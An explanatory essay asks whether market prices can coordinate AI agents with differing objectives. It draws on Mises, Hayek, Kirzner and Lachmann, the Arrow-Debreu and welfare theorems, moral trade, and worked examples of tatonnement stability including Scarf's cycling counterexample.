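# Can prices coordinate AI agents that do not share values? Mises, Hayek and the stability of exchange

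## What did Mises and Hayek mean by catallaxy?

A catallaxy is the order that arises when many agents with separate ends adjust to one another through exchange under common rules. The word comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992). His older colleague Ludwig von Mises (1881–1973) had already used a related word, catallactics, for the theory of exchange ratios and prices. Both belonged to the Austrian school of economics, which explains markets by starting from individuals' choices and limited knowledge. They held that people can coordinate without agreeing on a common goal, because their trades produce prices, and each person can adjust to those prices without asking what anyone else wants.

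Mises and Hayek wrote about human beings, but companies and individuals now use AI agents to buy, sell and negotiate for them. If the Austrian argument carries over, these agents might coordinate through prices despite having different objectives. That would not show that the agents follow the rules of ownership or that the result is safe for people.

### An economy and a catallaxy

In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek (1982) reserves the word "economy" for something like a household, a farm or a firm, where somebody allocates known means among competing ends according to one plan and one ranking of those ends. A country has no such plan or ranking. What people call the national economy is a network of many economies, each with its own plan and ranking. Hayek named this network a "catallaxy", from the Greek verb *katallattein*, which ordinarily meant to trade one thing for another but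 could also mean to accept an outsider into the community or to make a friend of an enemy.

Much of Hayek's argument relies on the last of those meanings. As long as cooperation required a common purpose, people with different aims were rivals for the same means. Barter changed this, because two people who want different things can both gain by swapping without agreeing on what the swap is for. They need only rules that settle who owns what and how property is transferred by consent. The more their needs differ, the more likely they are to gain from exchange. Hayek called a society of this sort "means-connected" as opposed to "ends-connected".

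Hayek acknowledged that people in a catallaxy sometimes contribute to ends they would disapprove of if they knew about them. He also acknowledged that a market does not guarantee that more important needs are met before less important ones, because its members have no common ranking of needs. He claimed only that a market tends toward a Pareto efficient allocation, in which nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. Many allocations meet this condition, and which of them a market approaches depends on who has the income to buy.

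### How a price comes out of rankings

Mises explained where prices come from. Suppose Ada would pay up to $100 for a second-hand bicycle and Xi would sell one for anything above $30. If they meet alone, they can agree on any price between those figures, and theory does not determine which. Mises argues in *Chapter XVI. Prices* of his treatise *Human Action* that the range narrows as more traders arrive.

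Two more buyers and two more sellers join the market. Ben would pay up to $80 for a bicycle, and Cy would pay up to $70. Yves wants at least $60 for his, and Zoe wants at least $90 for hers. Each seller owns one bicycle, each buyer wants one, and all three bicycles are alike.

| Price | Willing buyers | Willing sellers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | Ada, Ben, Cy | Xi, Yves | Three people want two bicycles, so somebody bids more |
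| $75 | Ada, Ben | Xi, Yves | Two bicycles change hands |
| $85 | Ada | Xi, Yves | One bicycle stays unsold, so a seller asks less |

At $65, buyers want one more bicycle than sellers offer, so there is an excess demand of one. At $75 excess demand is zero, which makes $75 an equilibrium price, as is any other price between $70 and $80. The limits of four people determine this range. Ben is the marginal buyer, the least eager of those who buy, and Zoe is the most willing of the sellers who stay out. The price cannot exceed the lower of their two limits. Yves is the marginal seller, and Cy is the keenest of the buyers who stay out. The price cannot fall below the higher of their two limits, which is Cy's $70, even though Cy does not buy a bicycle. In symbols, max(60, 70) ≤ p ≤ min(80, 90).

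Each of these figures shows how someone ranks a bicycle against money, not how much they want it. Ben's $80 means that he would rather have the bicycle than $80, but would rather have $81 than the bicycle. Mises insisted that valuations are only rankings of this kind, so nobody can add them up or compare Ben's desire with Yves's reluctance on a common scale. Money prices can be added, and his argument about economic calculation depends on that difference. He also rejected the old notion that people exchange things of equal value. Ben and Yves trade at $75 only because Ben ranks the bicycle above $75 and Yves ranks $75 above the bicycle.

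The traders' reasons for their rankings don't affect the price band. Ben may plan to give the bicycle away, and Yves may be raising money for a cause that Ben detests. But the example does assume that all six traders value dollars and accept that a bicycle belongs to its seller until the sale.

### What it means for a market to rest

After two sales at $75, Ada and Ben own bicycles and Zoe still has hers. Trading stops because the most anyone else will pay is Cy's $70, which is less than any of the three owners would accept. In *Human Action* (1949), Mises called this the plain state of rest. He thought real markets reach it repeatedly, for instance whenever a stock exchange closes for the day, but that it does not last. If Cy's bus route closes overnight and Cy will now pay $95, Ben would sell for anything above $80 and Zoe for anything above $90, so the next bicycle sells for between $80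 and $90.

The final state of rest, by contrast, is the position a market would reach if every pressure now acting on prices worked itself out and nothing new happened in the meantime. Mises held that no market ever reaches it, because something new always happens first. He kept the concept because he believed that at each moment the market is moving toward some final state, even though the next piece of news will change what that state is.

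Mises added a deliberate fiction, the evenly rotating economy, in which the market price of everything equals its final price and people repeat the same transactions day after day. Trade continues, but prices never change. Nobody earns a profit or suffers a loss by predicting the future better or worse than others. Imagining an economy without profit and loss is meant to help economists see what causes them in the real one. Mises knew the fiction was unrealistic. Without uncertainty, nobody would need to hold cash, and he described the inhabitants as "soulless unthinking automatons".

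So anyone who cites Mises for the view that prices settle has to be careful, because he held that trading comes to rest temporarily but denied that prices ever settle permanently.

### Hayek on knowledge

Hayek approached the same problem by asking what people know. He thought equilibrium has a clear meaning for one person, namely that all the person's actions belong to a single plan. A society has no single plan, so Hayek (1937), in *Economics and knowledge*, proposed that a society is in equilibrium when its members' plans are compatible, meaning that some course of outside events would let all of them succeed. In his example, brickmakers and plumbers prepare materials for a certain number of houses while buyers save up for a certain number. If the numbers match, everyone may succeed, though a fire or a new invention could still upset their plans. If the numbers do not match, somebody will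 have to change plans whatever happens outside. Prices may change in such an equilibrium, as long as people expect the change.

On this definition, a tendency toward equilibrium means that people's expectations about one another become more accurate. Hayek called this "clearly an empirical proposition", so it could be false, and he admitted that economists were "pretty much in the dark" about when it holds and how people acquire the knowledge. The usual demonstrations assumed a perfect market in which everybody knows whatever is relevant to their decisions, and he objected that this assumes the conclusion. Even if outside facts stay constant, each person learns partly from what others do while the others revise their own plans, and Hayek saw no reason why the revisions must ever end. The same difficulty applies to any agents that learn from each other.

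Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that people learn partly through prices. If a source of tin fails, or somebody finds a new use for tin, its price rises. Manufacturers who use it economise or turn to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, and the adjustment spreads to people who have never heard of the original event. They do not need to know the cause, because the right response is the same either way. Hayek claimed only that people "move in the right direction", not that they respond perfectly. His thought experiment explains how a price can stand in for knowledge that no single person has, but it does not show how well prices do this in any particular market. It also gives a reason to be wary of treating steady prices as good in themselves, because if the price of tin had stayed fixed after the mine failed, manufacturers would not have learned from it that tin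 was scarcer.

In a 1968 lecture, translated into English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), Hayek argued that competition has to discover the goods, costs and wants that economic models take as given. Nobody knows in advance who can make a thing most cheaply, just as nobody knows who will win a race. He now preferred "order" to "equilibrium", because a true equilibrium would mean that discovery had ended, whereas order comes in degrees and can survive change. Plans come to fit together through negative feedback, as people whose plans fail revise them. Disappointment is therefore part of how a market works, so a market can't be expected to leave every participant content.

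Hayek argued that nobody can verify the merits of competition in the cases that matter, because an observer would already have to know the facts that competition is supposed to uncover. He allowed that one could test the theory in an artificial market where the observer knows everything, but thought the outcome would be "of little interest". This seems too severe. An experimenter who assigns limits to six traders, and tells each trader only their own, can check whether the price enters the band between $70 and $80, which none of the traders could have calculated. Hayek's warning still applies to how much unsuspected knowledge a real market would turn up, since such an experiment cannot show that.

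### Kirzner against Lachmann

Hayek had left open what brings people's expectations into line. Israel Kirzner, who developed Mises's ideas at New York University, answered that entrepreneurs do. If bicycles sell for $75 in one town and $110 in the next, an alert person can buy in the first and sell in the second, which narrows the gap. In a 1985 passage that DBx (2017) reproduces on the blog Cafe Hayek, Kirzner describes market prices as disequilibrium exchange ratios. They reflect people's errors as well as their discoveries, and each error is a chance to profit for whoever notices it. In *The meaning of market process*, Kirzner (1992) concedes that markets never reach equilibrium but holds that alertness to such errors creates powerful tendencies toward it.

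His colleague Ludwig Lachmann was not persuaded. In the opening essay of *New Directions in Austrian Economics* (Spadaro, ed., 1978), Lachmann argued that people's expectations differ as naturally as their tastes do, because the future is unknowable, and that no market can make them converge. A stock exchange balances those who expect a rise against those who expect a fall, but only for the day. The next day's news changes some minds and the balance moves. A tendency toward consistent expectations may exist, but it is only "one among others". Lachmann also asked what a market is coordinating if knowledge goes out of date while the coordinating is still under way. *From Lachmann to Lucas* (Garrison, 1986) traces these doubts to the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who extended Mises's subjectivism about values to expectations.

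Kirzner replies that tastes, resources and techniques do change unpredictably, but generally not so fast that alert traders can never catch up. That is a factual claim, and it could be true of one market and false of another. Lachmann's own comparison of potatoes and shares also suggests that markets differ in this way. Growers and eaters of potatoes mostly stay on their own side of the market, and costs and tastes anchor the price, while a shareholder can buy in the morning and sell in the afternoon with no such anchor. Judging by these arguments, Kirzner has the better case for ordinary goods and Lachmann for assets.

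Alertness does not always stabilize a market, either. In *Creativity and/or Alertness* (1999), Kirzner recalls the contrast he once drew between his own entrepreneur, who moves the market toward equilibrium, and Joseph Schumpeter's, who disrupts an existing one. Mario Rizzo, in a Liberty Matters essay (2017), calls Kirzner's view a framework for a theory and not yet a theory. Rizzo reads Kirzner as judging a market by how quickly and fully its participants correct errors.

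### Traders that are not people

An AI agent is a computer program that takes in information about its situation, chooses actions and carries them out, often over many steps and without a person approving each one. Many current agents consist of a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, connected to tools such as a web browser or a payment account. An agent's objective is what its choices aim at. Training first shapes the objective by making some kinds of behaviour more likely, and instructions such as "find a bicycle for under $80" then narrow it. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Two copies of one model can bargain against each other for different principals. An agent can also follow its instructions exactly and still miss what its principal wanted, because the instructions may not have expressed it.

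In Mises's account of price, such a trader only has to rank goods against money and keep that ranking long enough to make a sale. It does not need feelings, or aims like those of the other traders. An agent whose ranking changed with the wording of an offer would have no definite limit on what it would pay or accept, and the price band in the bicycle market would become less clear.

The entrepreneurial half of the theory is harder for AI agents to satisfy. Mises denied that anything in a market is automatic, and Rizzo stresses that the people who correct errors are not "mechanical pre-programmed agents" but can see a problem afresh. This counts against an agent that follows a fixed trading rule, but much less against one that can redraft its plan when a supplier fails.

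Similarity among agents may matter more. Mises remarked that prices would adjust to news all at once if an angel told every trader the same thing and advised each on how to respond, but he thought this absurd for human beings. Copies of one model reading the same data come closer to that situation than people do, even when their principals want different things.

### Shared ends, shared rules, shared money

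Here, "shared values" means a common ranking of ends. This is different from common rules of conduct and from a common medium of exchange, though people often confuse the three. Each can exist without the others. Two hospitals may both put treating the sick above everything else and still quarrel over who owns an ambulance. Ben and Yves share rules but no ends. Two villages can respect each other's property and trade grain for cloth without money, while rival gangs may all prize dollars and recognise no one's title to them.

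Hayek argued that exchange needs shared rules but not shared ends. He allowed that members of a catallaxy do have one common, "purely instrumental" purpose, which is to keep the order going, since all of them pursue their own ends better within it. That purpose does not motivate an agent that gains more by breaking the rules than by keeping them. Something else would have to make such an agent keep the rules, such as enforcement or an objective that includes following them for their own sake.

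### Three senses of stability

A market can be "stable" in several senses. *Price stability* means that exchange ratios stop moving, or return to where they were after a disturbance. *Trade at rest* means that no agents see a further exchange they would all accept, which Mises calls the plain state of rest. The bicycle market had come to rest after two sales, but the price still jumped the next day. By contrast, trade in the evenly rotating economy continues forever at constant prices.

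*Rule stability* means that no agent or group expects to gain by breaking the rules of ownership and contract. The price table leaves out the choice to break those rules. Cy would have paid $70 for a bicycle but went home without one. The traders' limits explain why Cy did not buy a bicycle, but not why Cy did not steal one.

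## Can agents with different objectives agree on a price?

If nobody steals, agents with different objectives can easily agree on a price, as the bicycle traders did. Agreement becomes difficult when an agent's objective depends on something besides its own holdings, such as what another agent has or what happens to a thing they share.

### Where the gains come from

Two AI agents, A and B, both use data and compute (processing time on computer chips), and there are 10 units of each. A always spends 30 percent of its wealth on compute and 70 percent on data, while B always spends 60 percent on compute and 40 percent on data. An agent behaves like A if its objective is to maximise c^0.3 × d^0.7, where c and d are the amounts of compute and data it ends up with. B's exponents are 0.6 and 0.4.

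If each agent starts with 5 units of both goods, A gains by selling a little compute at any rate above 3/7 (about 0.43) units of data per unit of compute, and B gains by buying a little at any rate below 3/2, so any rate in between suits both. Each agent's limit is its spending share for compute divided by its share for data, multiplied by the data it holds per unit of compute.

If B had A's objective, both limits would be 0.43 and neither agent could gain from a swap, so the whole gain here comes from the difference in objectives. But different objectives give agents a reason to trade only if they lead the agents to value one good differently relative to another. If A wanted to calculate digits of π and B digits of e, and both needed compute and data in the same proportions, they would have no reason to trade. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay on how groups with different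 values might share the future, describes a similar case. Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different deities, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie's values look more like Bob's, but she can probably strike a better bargain with Claudia.

### Same objectives, different prices

Now suppose A owns all the compute and B owns all the data. Let p be the price of a unit of compute, measured in units of data. A's wealth is 10p, and A spends 30 percent of it on compute, which buys 3 units at any price. B spends 60 percent of its 10 units of data on compute, which buys 6/p units. Excess demand is zero when 3 + 6/p = 10, so p is 6/7, or about 0.86. At that price, A sells 7 units of compute for 6 units of data.

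Suppose instead that A also owns half the data, so A's wealth is 10p + 5 and B's is 5. Together they want 3 + 1.5/p + 3/p units of compute, which equals 10 when p is about 0.64.

| What A owns at the start | Price of compute, in data | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each good | 0.82 | 3.3 compute, 6.4 data | 6.7 compute, 3.6 data |
| All the compute | 0.86 | 3 compute, 6 data | 7 compute, 4 data |
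| All the compute and half the data | 0.64 | 5.3 compute, 8 data | 4.7 compute, 2 data |

The objectives and the totals are the same in every row. Compute is cheapest in the last row because A, which spends most of its wealth on data, owns a larger share of the wealth there. The price would be close to 3/7 (about 0.43) if A owned nearly everything and close to 3/2 if B did. These two objectives are compatible with any price in between, depending on who owns what, so the price alone does not measure how useful compute is.

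After trading in the second row, A's limit is 3/7 × 6/3 and B's is 3/2 × 4/7, which both equal the market price of 6/7. The agents' objectives still differ, but they now place the same value on one more unit of compute, so neither gains by trading further at that price.

All this assumes that each agent takes the price as given. Two agents alone would haggle, like Ada and Xi over the bicycle, and might settle on another rate. The assumption is more plausible if A and B each stand for a thousand similar agents.

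### What Arrow and Debreu proved

With two goods, one short equation gives the price. With thousands of goods whose prices depend on each other, it is not obvious that any set of prices could balance every market at once. The economists Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that such prices exist if the following conditions hold:

- Everyone takes prices as given. Consumers choose the best bundle of goods they can afford, and firms maximise profit.
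- Each consumer's ranking of bundles is continuous, with no sudden jumps, and no bundle is so good that nothing could improve on it. A consumer who prefers one bundle to another also prefers any blend of the two to the worse one.
- Firms cannot make something from nothing or run production backwards, and they do not become more productive by growing.
- Each consumer could live on part of what they own and still have some of every good left to sell.

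At equilibrium prices, no good is in excess demand, and any good in excess supply is free. To prove that such prices exist, Arrow and Debreu treated the economy as a game and added an imaginary player who chooses the prices and whose payoff is the total value of excess demand. They generalised John Nash's theorem about games to show that all the players can be doing their best at the same time. When they are, the imaginary player cannot gain by raising any price, so no good is in excess demand.

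The condition about blends can fail for agents that need one large block of a good and have no use for half of it. For example, three agents might each own 4 units of compute and 4 of data, and each care only about whichever good they have more of. If the goods trade one for one, each agent can afford 8 units of either. At least two of them will choose the same good and want 16 units between them, but there are only 12. At any other rate, all three want the cheaper good. So no equilibrium price exists. Adding a fourth agent of the same kind would make one-for-one trade work, because two agents could take all the compute and the other two all the data.

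Arrow and Debreu called their last condition "clearly unrealistic". The example above breaks it, since A can start with no data, but a price still exists. They also proved a second theorem in which each person only needs to be able to supply some kind of labour that always helps to make a good everyone wants. The important condition is that everyone has something to sell at a price above zero. In their example of failure, labour is useless without some scarce resource. At any positive wage, more people may want to work than can be employed with the resource, while at a wage of zero, firms want workers but nobody offers to work. An agent with nothing to sell has no influence on prices, however important its objective.

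They did not address the separate questions of whether only one such set of prices exists and whether trading would lead to it.

### Efficient for whom?

According to the first welfare theorem, an equilibrium allocation is Pareto efficient if everyone takes prices as given, every good the agents care about has a market, and each agent's objective depends only on its own holdings and can always be improved by spending a little more. The theorem does not require the condition about blends.

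The second row of the table shows why this is true. At a price of 6/7, A's wealth is worth 8.57 units of data and B's is worth 10. Any bundle that A prefers to its 3 compute and 6 data must cost more than 8.57, or A would have bought it. Any bundle that A likes equally well must cost at least 8.57, or A could have bought it and used the leftover wealth to get more. The same holds for B, with 10 in place of 8.57. So any allocation that is better for one agent and no worse for the other would cost more than 18.57 in total. But all the compute and data together are worth 18.57, so no such allocation is possible. An essay on Arrow from the Econometric Society proves the general case in the same steps.

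The proof does not require comparing A's gain with B's. All three rows of the table are efficient, and so is giving everything to A. Under somewhat stronger conditions, the second welfare theorem shows that a market can reach any efficient allocation if someone first redistributes what the agents own. Choosing among efficient allocations therefore means choosing who should own what, and the theory of exchange gives no basis for that choice.

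In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) look for such grounds in the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's work on fair shares. They propose auctions in which AI agents bid for compute, data and other shared resources, with an equal starting budget for each user. The result is fair in Dworkin's sense if no user prefers another user's bundle to their own. The first row of the table passes this test, but the third fails because A ends up with more of both goods. Tomašev and colleagues concede that even with equal budgets, more capable agents may bid more cleverly or make better use of what they win.

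When an agent buys for somebody else, the theorem applies to the objective the agent acts on, which may not be what its principal wants. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that prices can still reflect what people want if each buyer is small and the agents' mistakes are independent and average to zero. But the mistakes add up if many agents favor the same marketplace or the same third party manipulates them.

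### Objectives that depend on what others have

*Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium* (Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues, 2009) examines what happens to these theorems when agents care about each other's holdings. Prices may not change, but the first welfare theorem no longer holds. An agent that ranks its own bundles the same way whatever others have will buy and sell as a selfish agent would, provided it still always wants more for itself. Envious, generous and indifferent agents can therefore produce identical prices, and an observer can't tell from the market which kind they are.

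Their most extreme example is a "hateful society" of two agents. Each agent's score is its own benefit from consumption minus twice the other's benefit. The two scores add up to minus the total benefit, so if anyone consumes anything, at least one agent scores below zero. Consuming nothing is therefore Pareto efficient.

Suppose the compute market has thousands of agents like A, each owning only compute, and as many like B, each owning only data, and every agent has one enemy of the other type. Each agent's score is its own benefit minus twice its enemy's. They still trade at 6/7, because an agent that refused would not hurt its enemy, which would trade with someone else. By the formulas above, each A gets a benefit of 4.87 and each B gets 5.60, so A's score is about −6.3 and B's about −4.2. If nobody had traded, every agent would have lacked one of the goods, and every benefit and score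 would have been zero. Voluntary trade at an equilibrium price has therefore left every agent worse off by its own standard, whereas two enemies who met alone would not have made the deal.

If spite is milder, and each agent subtracts only half its enemy's benefit, the scores are 2.1 and 3.2, and both still gain from trade. As long as each agent gives its enemy's benefit less weight than its own, some division of the gains leaves both better off. Dufwenberg and colleagues generalise this into the condition that any extra resources can be shared out so that everyone gains. The second welfare theorem still holds under that condition.

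Goodwill can also lead to waste. In another of their examples, two agents own one unit each of a single good and a third has nothing. Each owner values the other owner's consumption at 1 per unit, the third agent's at 2/3 and its own at 0. Neither will give to the third agent, because each values a gift to the other owner more. If both gave their unit to the third agent, each owner's score would rise from 1 to 4/3 and the third agent's from 0 to 2, but they would need a joint agreement to do this.

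### Opposite wishes for the same thing

A and B can each have their own compute, but a valley cannot be both flooded and dry. Suppose agent D owns a valley and plans to flood it, while agent C's objective is to keep it dry. If neither cares about anything else, they have nothing to bargain over, because whatever helps one hurts the other. D would even refuse a coin toss, since any chance of a dry valley is worse for D than its present plan. Both outcomes are Pareto efficient, and the valley is flooded because D owns it.

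A second good that both value can change this. If C would pay up to 8 units of data to keep the valley dry and D would accept 5, any payment between 5 and 8 makes both better off, even though they still disagree completely about the valley. If C had owned the valley from the start, it would have stayed dry without any payment, so in this case ownership decides only whether C has to pay.

In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) applies this reasoning to ethics. He defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, while Paul cares about global poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. Paul agrees to give up meat if Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice for a cause the other cares about more, and each thinks the world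 is better as a result.

In Ord's second example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. They agree to give both sums to Oxfam instead, a charity they both support. Suppose Rebecca values a dollar for her own side at 1, a dollar for the other side at −k, and a dollar for Oxfam at v. The outcome is worth 1,000 − 1,000k to her without the deal and 2,000v with it, so she gains if v is greater than (1 − k)/2. If she thinks the two campaigns are equally effective, k is 1 and any positive value for Oxfam is enough. If she thinks her side is twice as effective, k is 1/2 and a dollar for Oxfam has to be worth more than a quarter as much to her as a dollar for her own campaign. Christopher gains if the same condition holds for his own values of k and v.

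Adding a payment or a lottery can sometimes make a deal acceptable to both parties. Ord imagines two people who each plan to spend a Sunday on their own project. They would achieve far more together, but each would slightly rather work alone than join the other's project. For example, each might value working alone at 4, teamwork on their own project at 10 and teamwork on the other's at 3. Neither project is acceptable to both, but a coin toss between them is worth 6.5 to each. Any lottery that gives each project at least a 1 in 7 chance is at least as good for both as working alone. They could also choose one project and have its owner move some charitable donations to a cause the other prefers. For both to do at least as well as working alone, the other person must gain at least 1 from the change in donations and the owner must lose no more than 6.

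### When no acceptable bargain exists

Ord compares every possible deal with the default, meaning what would happen without one. If no outcome is better than the default for both sides, even with lotteries and side payments, no bargain is possible. In the valley, this happens if D wants 12 units of data and C will pay only 8, or if C would pay 12 but owns only 3. It also happens if D ranks flooding above any amount of anything else. The default depends partly on what each agent could take without a deal, which in turn depends on how well third parties enforce the other agent's property rights.

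Forethought doubts that agents have much to offer each other if each values every extra unit of resources as much as the last and has one very particular use for them. The exception is what the essay calls a hybrid good, which serves two objectives at once. For example, if one group values only bliss and another mainly wisdom, they could agree to create a society of beings who have both.

Even when a bargain would benefit both parties, they may not trust each other enough to make it. Victoria cannot easily check what Paul eats, although asking him every year or holding a deposit would help. It is harder for her to know whether Paul would have given up meat anyway, in which case she is paying for nothing. Ord thinks contracts cannot solve this second problem. He also observes that trade of this kind is strikingly rare. Websites did help thousands of Americans look for partners to swap votes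 with in the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections. But Repledge, a 2012 site for cancelling out donations to opposing parties, closed before making any trades. The gains from moral trade are well established in theory, but there is much less evidence that people can achieve them in practice.

The prospect of payment can also encourage people to make the default worse. Ord notes that someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He thinks this would not make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop offering to pay if they believed the offers did more harm than good. That answer does not work against threats. In Forethought's example, Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob, who cares about them, gives her some of his resources. If Bob refuses, Alice may carry out the threat. Whether he refuses or gives in,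 he is worse off than if she had never been there.

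## Does economic theory guarantee that prices settle?

Arrow and Debreu proved that equilibrium prices exist under certain conditions, but they did not show that a market would find them. Later economists proved that gradually adjusting prices settle when there are only two goods, or when every good is a substitute for every other. No such proof covers markets in general. A counterexample from 1960 shows that the simplest adjustment rule can fail to settle prices even when every agent is consistent.

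### Groping toward a price

The French economist Léon Walras described that rule in 1874. Economists call it tatonnement, French for "groping". Somebody announces a price for each good, and the agents report how much they would buy or sell. Each price then rises if its good is in excess demand and falls if its good is in excess supply. Nobody trades until every excess demand is zero. In the standard mathematical version, each price changes continuously, at a rate proportional to its good's excess demand.

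In the market for compute and data, when A owns all the compute and B owns all the data, A offers 7 units of compute at any price p and B wants 6/p units. The excess demand for compute is then 6/p − 7, which is positive when p is below 6/7 and negative when p is above it, so the price always moves toward 6/7.

With two goods, continuous tatonnement always reaches some equilibrium. With more goods, a change in one price also shifts demand for the others, and it is not obvious that the adjustments will end. Block, Arrow and Hurwicz (1959), in *On the Stability of the Competitive Equilibrium, II*, proved that they do end if all goods are gross substitutes, meaning that when the price of one good rises and the other prices stay the same, demand for every other good increases. Compute and data meet this condition. If data becomes more expensive, B is richer and buys more compute, while A keeps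 3 units as before. Negishi (1962), in *The Stability of a Competitive Economy*, gives a more general example with any number of goods, in which each agent spends a fixed share of its wealth on each good.

In one of the three proofs he sketches, Negishi compares each price with its equilibrium level. Suppose compute is the most overpriced good, at 40 percent above its equilibrium price. If all prices were 40 percent above equilibrium, supply and demand would still balance, because only the ratios between prices matter. But the other prices are lower than that, and since the goods are gross substitutes, those lower prices draw demand away from compute. Compute is therefore in excess supply, and its price falls. By the same reasoning, the most underpriced good is in excess demand, and its price rises. The largest percentage gap keeps shrinking until no gap is left.

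The condition fails whenever agents use two goods together, as they do computer chips and electricity, because higher chip prices can reduce demand for electricity. In his survey lecture *The Stability of General Equilibrium* (1975), Franklin Fisher called such conditions "wildly restrictive".

Fisher also asked who changes prices if everyone in the model takes them as given. Economists usually imagine an auctioneer, which he considered "at best an inconvenient fiction". The idea is more realistic for software, because a program that runs an exchange can collect orders and post new prices. Goktas, Chura and colleagues (2025) mention in *Tractable General Equilibrium* that people already use algorithms such as tatonnement to balance loads over networks and to solve models of cryptocurrency transactions.

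### When the adjustment is too large

A program cannot adjust a price continuously. It reads the orders, changes the price and reads the orders again. In the compute market, the rule becomes

new price = p + s × (6/p − 7),

where s is the step size, meaning how far the price moves for each unit of excess demand. This table starts from a price of 1 and rounds each result to two decimal places.

| Round | s = 0.1 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.3 |
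|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.47 |
| Eventually | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.60 and 1.50 by turns |

With the smallest step, the price falls steadily to equilibrium. With the middle one, it overshoots by less each time. With the largest, it never settles. At a price of 0.60, excess demand is 3, so the rule adds 0.90 and the price rises to 1.50. Excess demand is then −3, so the rule subtracts 0.90 and the price returns to 0.60.

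Near equilibrium, each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − (49/6)s, where s is the step size. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires s to be below 12/49, or about 0.245. Once s reaches 24/49, a single adjustment can push the price to zero. Yet the agents, their objectives and the equilibrium are the same in every column, and the continuous version of this market is stable.

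The limit of 0.245 applies only to this market. If there were 100 units of each good instead of 10, excess demand would be ten times as large at every price and the limit would fall to 0.0245. A rule that works well in a small market can therefore destabilize a larger one. Prices can also become unstable when several programs respond to the same signal. If three pricing programs each move a common price by 0.1 for every unit of excess demand, and none adjusts for the other two, their combined step is 0.3, which exceeds the original limit of 0.245.

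The 1959 proof of convergence was for continuous time, and researchers have had to add safeguards to make step-by-step versions work. *On the Convergence of Tâtonnement for Linear Fisher Markets* (2024) describes several. One keeps prices within fixed bounds. Another, which Cole and Tao published in 2019, caps the excess demand that enters the formula, so no round can raise a price by more than a set percentage. *Tâtonnement Dynamics for Fisher Markets with Chores* (2025) extends the theory to chores, which are tasks that agents would rather avoid and have to be paid to do. Step-by-step tatonnement converges there too, again only if the steps are small enough, partly because small steps keep every price away from zero.

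### Prices that circle for ever

Small steps are not always enough. Scarf (1960), in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*, constructed a market in which even continuous tatonnement never settles. It has three agents and three goods, which could be compute, data and storage:

- Agent 1 owns one unit of compute and wants equal amounts of compute and data.
- Agent 2 owns one unit of data and wants equal amounts of data and storage.
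- Agent 3 owns one unit of storage and wants equal amounts of storage and compute.

Each agent wants only two of the three goods, and an extra unit of one is useless to it without a matching unit of the other.

Call the prices p₁, p₂ and p₃. Agent 1's wealth is p₁, and a matched pair of compute and data costs p₁ + p₂, so it wants p₁/(p₁ + p₂) pairs. It keeps that much compute and sells the rest, which comes to p₂/(p₁ + p₂). Agent 3 wants to buy p₃/(p₃ + p₁) units of compute. The excess demands for the three goods are therefore

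z₁ = p₃/(p₃ + p₁) − p₂/(p₁ + p₂)

z₂ = p₁/(p₁ + p₂) − p₃/(p₂ + p₃)

z₃ = p₂/(p₂ + p₃) − p₁/(p₃ + p₁).

All three are zero when the prices are equal, and only then. Each agent then ends up with half a unit of each good it wants.

Now suppose that compute costs 2 and the other goods cost 1 each. Agent 1 keeps two thirds of its compute and sells a third, which is what agent 3 can afford. That market balances, so the high price of compute does not fall. But agent 1 is rich and wants two thirds of a unit of data, while agent 2 offers only half a unit, so the price of data rises. Agent 3 offers two thirds of a unit of storage but agent 2 wants only half, so the price of storage falls. In time data becomes the expensive good, which makes agent 2 rich and drives up the price of storage. Expensive storage then makes agent 3 rich, which drives the price of compute back up.

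We know this goes on for ever because two quantities never change. The first is the sum of the squared prices. When each price changes at a rate equal to its excess demand, the sum of squares changes at the rate 2(p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + p₃z₃). Each agent spends exactly what its goods are worth, so the total value of what the agents want equals the total value of what they own. The expression in brackets is therefore zero, a result economists call Walras's law.

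The second is the product of the prices, which changes at the rate p₂p₃z₁ + p₁p₃z₂ + p₁p₂z₃. Substituting the formulas for excess demand and collecting the terms that share a denominator gives

p₃(p₁ − p₂) + p₂(p₃ − p₁) + p₁(p₂ − p₃) = 0.

If prices start at 2, 1 and 1, their squares sum to 6 and their product is 2, and both totals stay the same as prices adjust continuously. The only equilibrium with the same sum of squares has all three prices at √2, where the product is about 2.83, so prices never reach it. Instead, they follow a closed loop through (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2). If prices adjust in discrete steps, they spiral outward, away from equilibrium.

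Scarf anticipated the objection that agents who insist on fixed proportions are too contrived to matter, and constructed a second class of examples in which agents change their proportions slightly when relative prices change. If a 1 percent change in relative price shifts the mix by about a quarter of a percent, prices move away from equilibrium whenever each agent, at equal prices, wants more than twice as much of its own good as of the next one. Small changes in what the agents own or want do not restore stability, and Scarf concluded that instability is "a relatively common phenomenon". When people traded in a laboratory version of his first economy, average prices circled in the direction he predicted (*Global instability in experimental general equilibrium*, 2004).

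Scarf thought his examples could mean that real economies are sometimes unstable, that tatonnement is the wrong model of how prices adjust, or that goods rarely complement each other in this way. In *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example*, Kumar and Shubik (2004) found that the same equilibrium can be stable under one adjustment rule and unstable under another, which gives some support to the second possibility.

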